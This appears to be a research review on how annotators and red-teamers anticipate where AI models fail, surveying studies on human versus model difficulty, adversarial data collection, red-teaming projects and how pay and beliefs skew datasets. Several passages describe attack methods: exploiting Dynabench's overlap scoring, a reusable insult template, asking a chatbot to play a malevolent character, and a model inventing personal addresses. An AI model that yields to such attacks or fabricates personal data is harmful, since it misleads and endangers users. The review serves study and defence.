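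Easy mistakes do not always put people off more than hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = 0.161). Easy errors did not matter more when there were several of them. The researchers also tested whether easy errors did at least as much harm as two additional hard ones, and one of the two comparisons supported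 this.

Participants did rate AI's likely usefulness lower after easy errors than after hard ones, as expected (p = 0.036). This is weak evidence after several null results, but it may help explain the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked for beliefs about particular questions after a single answer. Anthis and colleagues showed people ten results and a summary that included the error rate, so people probably had less to infer from any one mistake. Their diagrams also had only three to seven boxes, so the "hard" ones may not have seemed very hard.

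Participants also responded weakly to the number of errors. Someone who took the observed success rate at face value and did not mind risk would have bid about $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Some of the participants' caution may have come from doubts about their own prompts, since they had to write prompts for the new diagrams.

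### How closely do human difficulty and model error match?

Projecting human difficulty onto models does little harm if models fail where people struggle. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and everyday jobs such as reformatting a list. They asked people how hard the questions seemed, then measured difficulty using features that matched those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition.

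This does not contradict the finding that ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to human difficulty, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues used additions of one to 100 digits, a far wider range than in school mathematics. They also sorted the questions into 30 groups by difficulty before calculating the correlation. Averaging within groups hides individual errors, so the averages can show a smooth downward trend even when nobody would have guessed many of the errors.

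Correlations are lower for individual questions. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared student and model difficulty on more than 3,200 questions in each of two exams. The correlations were 0.318 and 0.333, so student difficulty accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in model difficulty. Someone who knew which questions students failed would have some idea of where the models were weak, but would often be wrong about a particular question.

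The mismatch is most troubling on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues found hardly any level of difficulty at which the models could be trusted not to err, though GPT-4's science answers were nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any of the five areas, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. As an illustration, they describe a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeeds if the user types "3913 + 92 =". According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, the mismatch persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old, and the study left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, so its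 error rates are out of date and cannot settle whether current models have a level of difficulty at which they are reliable.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from a Japanese quiz in which two thirds of people correctly answered "lantern" but GPT-4o often answered "torch". "Torch" is a near miss, and some model errors do resemble human ones. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem about everyday cause and effect affected how likely both people and models were to answer correctly. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people and models made similar types of error on grid puzzles. But that comparison used only the 56 tasks on which both had erred at least once, so it can't show that models and people go wrong on the same tasks.

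### Forecasting an answer and checking one

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players saw questions with their correct answers and entered the probability that GPT-4 would get each one right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that players did only marginally better than random guessing. The game used GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns on the page that newer models probably behave very differently. The result also depends on the choice of questions. If many were included because GPT-4's answers were surprising, players would do worse than on ordinary questions.

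Even a good score in such a game would not show that a player can find errors. One common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and lower scores are better. If a model is right 80% of the time, a player who enters 50% for every question scores 0.25, while a player who enters 80% for every question scores 0.16. The second player scores much better without distinguishing one question from another, but data workers need to know which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

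Seeing the model's answer does not necessarily help. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people could not reliably judge from a model's explanations whether its answers were correct. People tended to overestimate accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark model outputs, participants often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they recognised as difficult. They were reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

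### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 report results more favourable to human judgement, although neither asked people to predict a model's answers. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of scientists to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and the scientists, three quarters of whom had doctorates, were right about 20% of the time.

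The scientists were much better than the models at knowing which predictions to trust. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. Their own accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Model accuracy also rose with the scientists' feasibility ratings and fell with their difficulty ratings, whereas the models' own ratings of the same questions had no consistent relationship with whether they answered correctly.

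Overall accuracy was 20%, so if it never fell below 5% at any rating, at most a fifth of the scientists' answers were to questions with the highest feasibility rating. The models also failed so often that a theory of failure could do little to improve predictions of their errors. For a model that is wrong 74% of the time, even a theory that picks out only errors has a lift of just 1.35 over picking questions at random. The ratings were more useful for finding the few questions that models could answer.

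The reverse is true for a model that rarely fails. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers gave three independent answers to each of 200 puzzles, and 54% of their answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 88.8% at its maximum reasoning setting.

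People and models tended to find the same puzzles hard. Sol solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people had solved, and 72.5% of the 43 that all three had missed. Predicting that Sol would fail on those 43 would therefore have been wrong almost three-quarters of the time. People and models both did better on puzzles with common words as answers, which gives some support to the belief that models struggle with obscure things.

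That is a harsh way to judge the theory, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a theory with a 15% hit rate. The accuracy figures that van Noord and Voors give for each group of puzzles are enough to calculate the other measures. The table shows how well "no person solved it" predicts failure for three models. Gemma 3 27B was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in the study, and GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model from April 2025.

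| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 61% | 41% | 11% |
| Hit rate | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Lift | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Coverage | 28% | 36% | 53% |

The hit rate is lowest for the strongest model, but the lift and coverage are highest. So a falling success rate, like the linguistics expert's, doesn't necessarily mean that a theory is out of date. Part of the increase in lift occurs because the highest possible lift rises from about 2.4 for GPT-4.1 to about 8.9 for Sol. The figures come from only 43 puzzles and from people who had tried to solve them. People who only looked at a puzzle and guessed how hard it was would probably do worse.

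### When human difficulty is a usable guide

A tester who needs only one failure can save a good deal of work by choosing questions that people find hard. If the tester chose at random from the puzzles that nobody solved, it would take between three and four attempts on average to find one that Sol gets wrong. It would take about nine attempts with puzzles from the whole set, and 21 with those that everybody solved. The saving depends on having questions of one kind that vary widely in difficulty. It would have been close to zero for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, where the model was no more likely to get hard questions wrong than easy ones.

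It also matters who judges the difficulty. The scientists rated individual questions in their own specialities after trying to answer them, while most participants in the other studies had a general impression of what is hard. A contractor with a doctorate in chemistry is better placed than a Prolific participant to rank chemistry questions, but has no obvious advantage outside chemistry. A ranking within one subject also doesn't justify predictions about another. Someone who sees a model fail at simple arithmetic and concludes that it must be hopeless at economics makes the mistake that Vafa and colleagues observed with Llama-2 70B, but in the opposite direction.

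How hard a question is for humans misleads people most when they use it to decide what they don't need to test, as with the railway question. Nearly half of Sol's errors were on puzzles that at least one of three people had solved, and 12% were on puzzles that all three had solved.

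## Are annotators and red-teamers better at it, and do practice and teaching help?

Practice on one model seems to make people better at fooling that model, and teaching can help them anticipate its failures. We don't know whether contracted data workers start out any better at this than other people. No published study appears to have collected their theories and checked them against a record of a current model's errors. The closest evidence comes from three annotators with training in linguistics, a few hundred crowdworkers, some students, and researchers who wrote tests for models that are now old.

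### Three annotators against a reading model

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own experience as annotators. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 questions about short passages, and each answer had to be a continuous stretch of the passage. The Dynabench platform ran a leading reading model of the time on every question and showed them the result. The model didn't change, so any improvement came from the annotators.

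In the sessions where one annotator worked alone, the fooling rate rose from 0 to 0.44, then 0.50, then 0.61. Sessions with two annotators stayed between 0.57 and 0.62, and the two sessions with all three had rates of 0.50 and 0.33. The rise in the solo sessions may reflect learning, but those sessions cover only 43 questions, an average of about 11 per session, so chance could easily explain the difference between 0.44 and 0.61. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 0, unless the first session was very short.

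The annotators could also skip any passage they thought would not yield a successful question, and they kept no record of skipped passages. If they got better at spotting hopeless passages, their fooling rate would have risen even if their questions had not improved.

The three annotators each rated, from 0 to 3, how confident they were that each of the 100 questions would fool the model. Their ratings were only weakly to moderately correlated, so they can't all have been good judges of which questions would work. One of them might have been, but Romero Diaz and colleagues don't compare the ratings with the results.

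By the end the annotators had a list of strategies. They suggested that the model did well with names, dates and short phrases, even when a passage contained several names that might have confused it. They thought it did worse when a question asked both "what" and "why", or when the answer depended on separate parts of the passage. They also suggested asking questions as a five-year-old would, and asking about causes and effects. Several of these ideas are specific enough to test. But the task required a hypothesis about the model's failure only for questions that had already fooled it, so the ideas that failed were not recorded. Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend that annotation software store each strategy with its success rate, which would supply much of the missing evidence.

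One of the strategies exploited the scoring rule. Dynabench compared the model's answer with the annotator's by counting the words they shared:

overlap score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the annotator's answer)

Any score above 0.4 counted as a correct answer. The model therefore got credit for answering "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which scored 0.73, when the right answer was a sequel to that film. The annotators counted ten cases in which they thought the platform had missed a real error. They also noticed that the model tended to give short answers, which they attributed to training with the same rule, and began asking for "full" ones. When they asked for the full location of a television plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but they wanted "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean".

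It is debatable whether the model misread anything there. The trick is also less reliable than it sounds. If the model's answer lies entirely inside the annotator's, the score falls below 0.4 only when the annotator's answer is more than four times as long. The island example scores 0.5 if every word counts, so Dynabench would probably have marked the model correct.

The annotators thought that familiarity with a subject helped. They fooled the model with all 4 of their science questions and 5 of 7 about literature, but only 8 of 23 about sport. They also found stories easier to work with than passages full of facts and lists, which were typical of the sport topics. There were too few questions to tell whether their knowledge, the style of the passages or luck made the difference.

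Pooling their ideas did not clearly help either. One person needed about 26 minutes for each successful question, while pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time and the group of three needed 74. The annotators suspected this was partly because they disagreed about what the model would do.

### How much do red-teamers differ?

Red-teamers differ a good deal in how often they succeed. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, analysed the early Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly. The 324 workers, all in the United States, came mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and made 38,961 attacks. Some workers were particularly effective, even after the researchers allowed for the model each person attacked, how harmful their plans were and the platform they came from.

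Effort was just as uneven. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. What those 50 believed about the models therefore had a large influence on the dataset.

Successful workers did not necessarily understand the models well. Some used a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y. A person who finds one template like this can produce hundreds of attacks from a single narrow theory. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so they had good reason to work quickly.

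The measure of success is also questionable. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each person's effectiveness using scores from a model trained to recognise harmful replies. The model was trained on red-teamers' own choices between pairs of replies, made during attacks that account for nearly half of the dataset. A worker whose idea of harm matched that of the most active workers might therefore have seemed more effective than one who found something unusual. People did not agree closely on which attacks succeeded either. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no.

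The project came close to recording folk theories in advance. Before each attack, workers wrote a short description of their plan. The researchers used these descriptions to control for how harmful the workers' intentions were, but did not report which kinds of plan succeeded. Records like these could be a starting point for testing red-teamers' theories, although a description such as "ask about theft" gives a subject but no reason to expect the model to fail.

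The crowd also missed things that the researchers found. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code, although the models had learned from some Python code. In informal tests, they discovered that a model trained to be helpful would play a malevolent character if asked, a type of attack absent from the released data. Knowing how the model worked and what its training had rewarded probably gave them the idea. This is an anecdote, not a comparison of experts with crowdworkers, but it fits the pattern of theories that work but leave a lot out.

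Red-teamers given looser instructions do not necessarily search more widely. *STAR* (2024) compares the Anthropic project with a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Both gave participants fairly open instructions, and in both, attacks clustered in areas the organisers had not described as main targets, such as malicious use and the release of personal information. It recommends more structured instructions and treats disagreement between red-teamers as information worth keeping.

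### Finding errors that a model is sure about

Checking a model's confidence scores can help find uncertain predictions, but it misses confident mistakes. For *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid Mechanical Turk workers to look for mistakes by two web page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The job was much like adversarial data collection today.

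Random checks are a poor way to find hate speech that a classifier has missed. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. A person who can think of an unusual form of hate speech and search for it has an advantage.

The researchers had to redesign the task several times to get the errors they wanted. At first, workers sometimes waited several hours to learn whether the system had misclassified a page. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers submitted harmless pages the system had flagged, since those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted the system was wrong. The researchers then set separate tasks for the two types of error, and made the bonus, up to 50 cents a page, depend on how confident the system had been in its mistake.

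In the final version, the hate speech system misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in a sample that students checked. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The students' sample contained equal numbers of pages from each level of the system's confidence, so it already held more errors than a purely random sample would. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the system had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless.

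These percentages are fooling rates, not hit rates, because workers saw the system's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. Given this, it is odd that almost three quarters of the submissions were not errors by the system. Some workers may have wanted the base pay of one cent for every five pages, or the small bonus for pages that the system had got right with low confidence. Others may have disagreed with the judges about what was offensive.

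The workers also found different kinds of errors from the students. A classifier trained on one set did poorly on the other. Within the workers' set, a classifier could learn to separate offensive pages from harmless ones quite accurately, and Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the workers had found whole areas where the systems failed, not just oddities. Developers therefore have good reason to use both workers looking for surprises and checkers reading a sample, because each group will catch some errors that the other misses.

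*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes a method that derives simple rules to approximate when a model makes confident predictions, then challenges workers with one rule at a time. Workers then only have to guess where the model's confidence is misplaced.

### Testing a theory on new examples

A group of similar errors can suggest a false theory. Suppose a model recognises skis in 80 of 100 photographs taken at night and in 80 of 100 taken by day. Someone who sees only the 20 failures at night will conclude that darkness is the problem, and every photograph will seem to confirm it. They don't see the 80 successes at night, which would refute the theory.

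Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people make this kind of mistake. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. In each group, an image model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups were random selections of errors, and others came from two tools, PlaneSpot and Domino, that group similar errors. For each group, the student wrote a description of where the model did badly, and the researchers checked the model on a further sample of images that fitted the description.

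They counted a theory as correct if

accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that fit the description > 20 percentage points

By this standard, 35% of theories were correct when students had seen random errors, 49% when they had used PlaneSpot and 73% when they had used Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers could find enough matching images to test 136 of the 180 theories, and about half of those were correct.

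The standard is fairly strict, so some of the "incorrect" theories may have identified real but weaker patterns. If the model detects 70% of giraffes, a theory is correct only if the model detects fewer than half of the giraffes the theory describes. That raises the miss rate from 30% to over 50%, a lift of at least 1.7. For a model with 95% accuracy, the same 20-point gap would require a lift of 5.

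Students had no easy way to tell a good theory from a bad one. Theories that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images on display were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all theories formed with the tools. Students also saw different patterns in the same images. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the groups that the tools had made. In 30% of the groups, each student gave a different one.

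This is the most direct test of stated theories in this part of the evidence, although the students were studying an image model and could see its errors. A data worker often has less evidence. Someone who remembers successful prompts and has mostly discarded the unsuccessful ones is in much the same position as a student looking at random errors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show people examples that contradict their theories, and one participant had asked to see more images for this purpose. A prompt writer who is paid per failure has little reason to look for such examples.

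### Teaching people where a model fails

Workers may be able to learn a model's failure patterns once someone else has found them. Stringham and colleagues tested this with 20 people, drawn from doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Participants read 20 MMLU questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each one or were unsure. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which an automatic method had generated for an earlier study, and judged the same questions again.

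Eighteen of the 20 participants improved at anticipating whether the model would fail. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the rest gained 11. But no group took the test twice without the lesson, so part of the gain could have come from seeing the questions a second time. Some participants still judged as few as a quarter of the questions correctly after the lesson.

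The results also varied widely by subject. The table gives some of the largest changes, along with all four declines.

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions matching no taught pattern | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
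| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues found that where accuracy fell, participants seemed to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question. Most of the subjects where accuracy rose were named in the descriptions. So a person can learn a correct theory and become less accurate by applying it too broadly. These figures are rough, because there were only 20 questions and some subjects had only one or two. A single misleading question might account for the whole drop in accuracy on machine learning.

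The gain on questions that matched no taught pattern is puzzling, because participants had no pattern to recognise. Perhaps they decided to trust the model when none of the taught weaknesses applied, or the lesson changed how much they trusted it in general. Either effect would help a user but wouldn't give a prompt writer new ideas about where to look for failures.

Prompt writers may find it easier to apply a theory than these participants did, because the participants had to decide whether somebody else's question fitted a description. A writer who has learned that a model struggles with elementary mathematics can write a question about it. But the writer still has to interpret the description, and a vague one could lead a whole team to write questions in areas where the model does well.

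The result may not hold for paid workers. Stringham and colleagues first tried six participants from Prolific. Some gave nonsensical reasons for their answers, and others misunderstood the task, for example by assuming they could consult other resources. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two participants in six to understand the task. They then turned to people they knew, whose questions they could answer more easily. Data workers who pass a selection test and get proper training might do better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

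Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had earlier taught people using the same descriptions and found no benefit. They measured how many questions the person and the model answered correctly together. A person may know that a model will fail at a statistics problem and still be unable to solve it, so the lesson would not improve the joint score. A data worker who wants to find errors needs to anticipate the failure, but writing the correct answer also takes subject knowledge.

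### How long does a correct theory stay correct?

A theory learned on one model may fail on the next. Wallace and colleagues saw the fooling rate fall over 20 rounds of retraining, whereas the annotators on Dynabench faced a model that did not change. Two projects from 2021 and 2022 give some idea of how well experts' theories hold up over time.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) proposed that language models repeat popular misconceptions because they learn from text that states them. If so, larger models should repeat them more often, because they reproduce such text more faithfully. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

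The researchers built a set of 817 questions in two stages. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, without testing them on the model first. Only the unfiltered second batch can be used to measure how often their theory correctly predicted a failure, but the main results combine the two. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet.

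A comparison with ordinary trivia supports the theory more strongly. The researchers changed one to three words in each of a set of questions to make trivia questions with the same form. Larger models did better on these, and the largest did well, while on the originals the larger models in a family generally did worse. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used in the filtering, showed the same decline. Part of the decline may have come from counting "No comment" as truthful, since the larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question.

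Lin and colleagues expected that making models bigger would not solve the problem but that fine-tuning or better prompts might, so their theory would stop being useful if either method worked. Recent scores are scarce, and *TriEval* (2026) tested small models on only 30 of the questions. Llama 3 8B got 40% right, Mistral 7B got 63%, and another model got 83%. Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations when the test required single letters, so its score doesn't measure how well it could answer the questions.

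With 30 questions, Mistral's score has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The questions have been public since 2021, so models may have learned these answers without becoming less prone to misconceptions in general. The errors common to all the models in *TriEval* mostly concerned deeply rooted cultural myths. That agrees with the original theory, but almost any theory would predict such errors on a test made up largely of popular misconceptions.

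*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models and sent in at least 300 examples each. The organisers then ran the tasks on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch theories that relied on the quirks of one model family. They gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. The others weren't necessarily wrong, since the judges also considered how important a task was.

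The organisers sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause of failure.

| Supposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions | 4 | Finishing a famous quotation with a different ending |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training data | 1 | A logical inference that people often get wrong |
| An easier task distracts the model from the real one | 4 | Answering a question after someone has added "not" |
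| Correct examples in the prompt suggest the wrong rule | 2 | Judging whether a bet was wise when every earlier example turned out as expected |

People found most of these tasks easy. When crowdworkers answered samples of the questions, they agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Someone who expected models to struggle with the same things people do would therefore have been unlikely to look for the failures the entrants found.

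Many of the trends did not hold in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that only sufficiently large models can ignore the distracting task.

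A worker can be wrong about how performance changes with model size and still be right that certain questions fool models. If accuracy on a task drops from 60% to 30% as models get bigger and then recovers to 50%, it is no longer true that bigger models do worse, but a prompt writer can still expect about half the questions to fool the model. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did on a task where a model had to ignore instructions hidden in its input. A worker who had tested only smaller models on that task might have given up on a good idea.

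The checks on private models could guard against theories that fitted only GPT-3, but not against changes in later models. Some of the failures persisted for a while. One winning task told models to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. GPT-4, released after the contest closed, still corrected a spelling error in one of the examples.

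## How do these beliefs shape the adversarial examples that get written?

Data workers' beliefs shape a set of adversarial examples mainly by influencing which questions workers try. Checking that the model failed on each example doesn't correct for this, because it can only remove questions, not add ones that nobody tried. Real datasets are heavily skewed in topic and question type, but beliefs are only one cause, along with instructions, pay and the target model's weaknesses.

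### Why checking for failure doesn't remove the skew

Let w(x) be the share of workers' attempts that go to input x, p(x) the share of users' questions that x makes up, and e(x) the probability that the model gets x wrong. A project that keeps only successful attempts collects failures in proportion to w(x) × e(x). Users meet failures in proportion to p(x) × e(x). Dividing the first by the second cancels e(x):

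share of collected failures ÷ share of failures users meet = k × w(x) / p(x)

Here k is the model's error rate on users' questions divided by its error rate on workers' attempts. Because k is the same for every input, the check leaves the skew w/p unchanged.

The same formula works for whole topics. In this example, workers write mostly about topic A, while users ask more about B and C.

| Topic | Workers' attempts (w) | Users' questions (p) | Error rate (e) | Collected failures | Failures users meet |
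|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 30% | 76% | 14% |
| B | 15% | 40% | 30% | 14% | 29% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 60% | 10% | 57% |

Out of 1,000 attempts, the workers collect 240 failures on A, 45 on B and 30 on C. They have little reason to suspect a problem, since nearly a third of their attempts succeed and every example they keep is a real failure. But the model errs on 42% of users' questions, so the lift of "the model is bad at topic A" is only 0.7, which means the model errs less often on questions about A than on the average question.

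Better beliefs would not remove the skew either. If workers knew which failures users meet and wrote examples in those proportions, keeping only the examples that fool the model would multiply the proportions by the error rate a second time, and C would make up 73% of the collection instead of 57%. The collected failures would match the ones users meet only if workers ignored their beliefs about failure and wrote what users ask, which would be very slow with a model that rarely errs.

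A developer who knew w and p could correct the proportions by weighting each example by p/w, which is 0.25 for A and 8 for C. But counting 30 examples eight times each gives less variety than 240 different examples, and weighting can't help a topic that nobody wrote about. The developer is also unlikely to know w, because it includes attempts that workers threw away. If workers choose a topic and then revise each question until the model fails, as Outlier instructs, the collected failures are split 80%, 15% and 5%, the same as the workers' first choices of topic.

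### Why a bonus per success narrows the search

A bonus for each success rewards workers for repeating a trick that works. For example, a worker might have questions about connected railway lines that fool the model 30% of the time, and an untested idea about tax law that has a 10% chance of working 60% of the time and a 90% chance of working 10% of the time. Ten attempts at the new idea would earn 1.5 bonuses on average, while ten more railway questions would earn 3. If ten attempts are enough to tell whether the idea is good, testing it adds an average of 0.03 bonuses to each later attempt, because there is a 10% chance of raising the success rate by 30 percentage points. The test therefore pays only if the worker expects to write more than 50 further prompts. Someone on a short contract, or who thinks the client will soon replace the model, would do better to keep writing railway questions.

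The developer would probably prefer that the worker test the model on tax law rather than write another railway question. The two-hundredth railway question is unlikely to teach a model as much as the first, but it earns the worker the same bonus. A tax question that fails to fool the model is some evidence that the model is sound on tax law, but the worker earns nothing for it and the project may not keep it. Each successful railway question also strengthens the worker's belief about railways and leads to more attempts. Anyone who later studies the dataset to learn where models fail will therefore find many railway questions.

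This loop can correct a false belief, at least for a while. Suppose the workers in the three-topic example divided each round's attempts in proportion to the previous round's successes. The ratio of attempts on topic C to attempts on topic A would double every round, because the model's error rate on C is twice as high. After ten rounds, about 98% of attempts would go to C. The workers would have found the model's weakest topic but nearly abandoned A and B, which account for 43% of the failures users encounter. A topic with no attempts in the first round would still have none.

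There is little evidence that bonuses have this effect on people. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project, argues that red-teamers drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identified harms make this worse. But it doesn't test the claim, and it paid its own red-teamers for their time rather than for successes. Paying for volume may also encourage repetition, as with the insult template in Anthropic's 2022 project.

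Automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another, is easier to interpret because researchers can set the reward exactly. *RedTopic* (2025) found that the topics of existing methods became less varied as their success rates rose. Against GPT-4o, one method's attacks were mostly about hackers and another's were mostly about assassins. Retraining the model under attack may not solve the problem. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating that model delayed the narrowing, but the runs had converged by the 24th iteration. People get bored and talk to colleagues, so their attacks may not narrow as far as a program's.

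An obvious remedy is to pay for novelty as well as success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) multiplies a score for success by a score for differing from earlier attacks, so an attack has to do reasonably well on both. The attacking model could easily raise its novelty score by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers had to penalise long attacks. Contractors paid a bonus for novelty might well learn to pad their examples in the same way.

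### How far red-teamers' subjects differ from users'

*STAR* also contains the closest available comparison of what red-teamers write with the failures users meet. It combines conversations from three red-teaming projects with real conversations in which users of a proprietary system had flagged undesired behaviour, and groups them all by similarity of meaning. The rows of the table below are five of the 20 groups, and each column is based on between 3,100 and 4,000 conversations.

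| Subject | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON event | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

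These figures give only a rough estimate of w/p. The red-team columns include attacks that failed, the last column depends on what users chose to flag, and the systems were different. Red-teamers were also looking for harm, whereas a user may flag any answer that is wrong or annoying. That alone could explain why advice made up almost a third of the flagged conversations and hardly any of the attacks. It can't explain why the three projects differ so much, since red-teamers in all of them were looking for harm. The Google DeepMind project told many of its red-teamers to seek out hate speech and stereotypes about particular groups, and its data reflect that.

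The Anthropic workers had far more freedom, but they still often chose the same subjects. In a sample of 1,000 attacks that reviewers tagged, Ganguli and colleagues found that the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. Attacks on the most popular subjects did not always succeed most often. Attempts to get offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on committing violence, though non-violent misconduct had a relatively high success rate among the five most common subjects. So these workers did not simply choose the subjects on which the model failed most, perhaps because they earned nothing extra for a successful attack.

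Labeling attacks by subject can also hide hallucinations. In a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, the model appeared to have invented some of the addresses it gave.

### Repetition within a subject

Even a set with a sensible list of topics may contain few distinct prompts. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured duplication in AdvBench and HarmBench, the two test sets from which several of the interviewed researchers had drawn prompts. It counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt in the set fell below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Even at 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to another prompt. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% of its prompts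 duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its mathematics sample.

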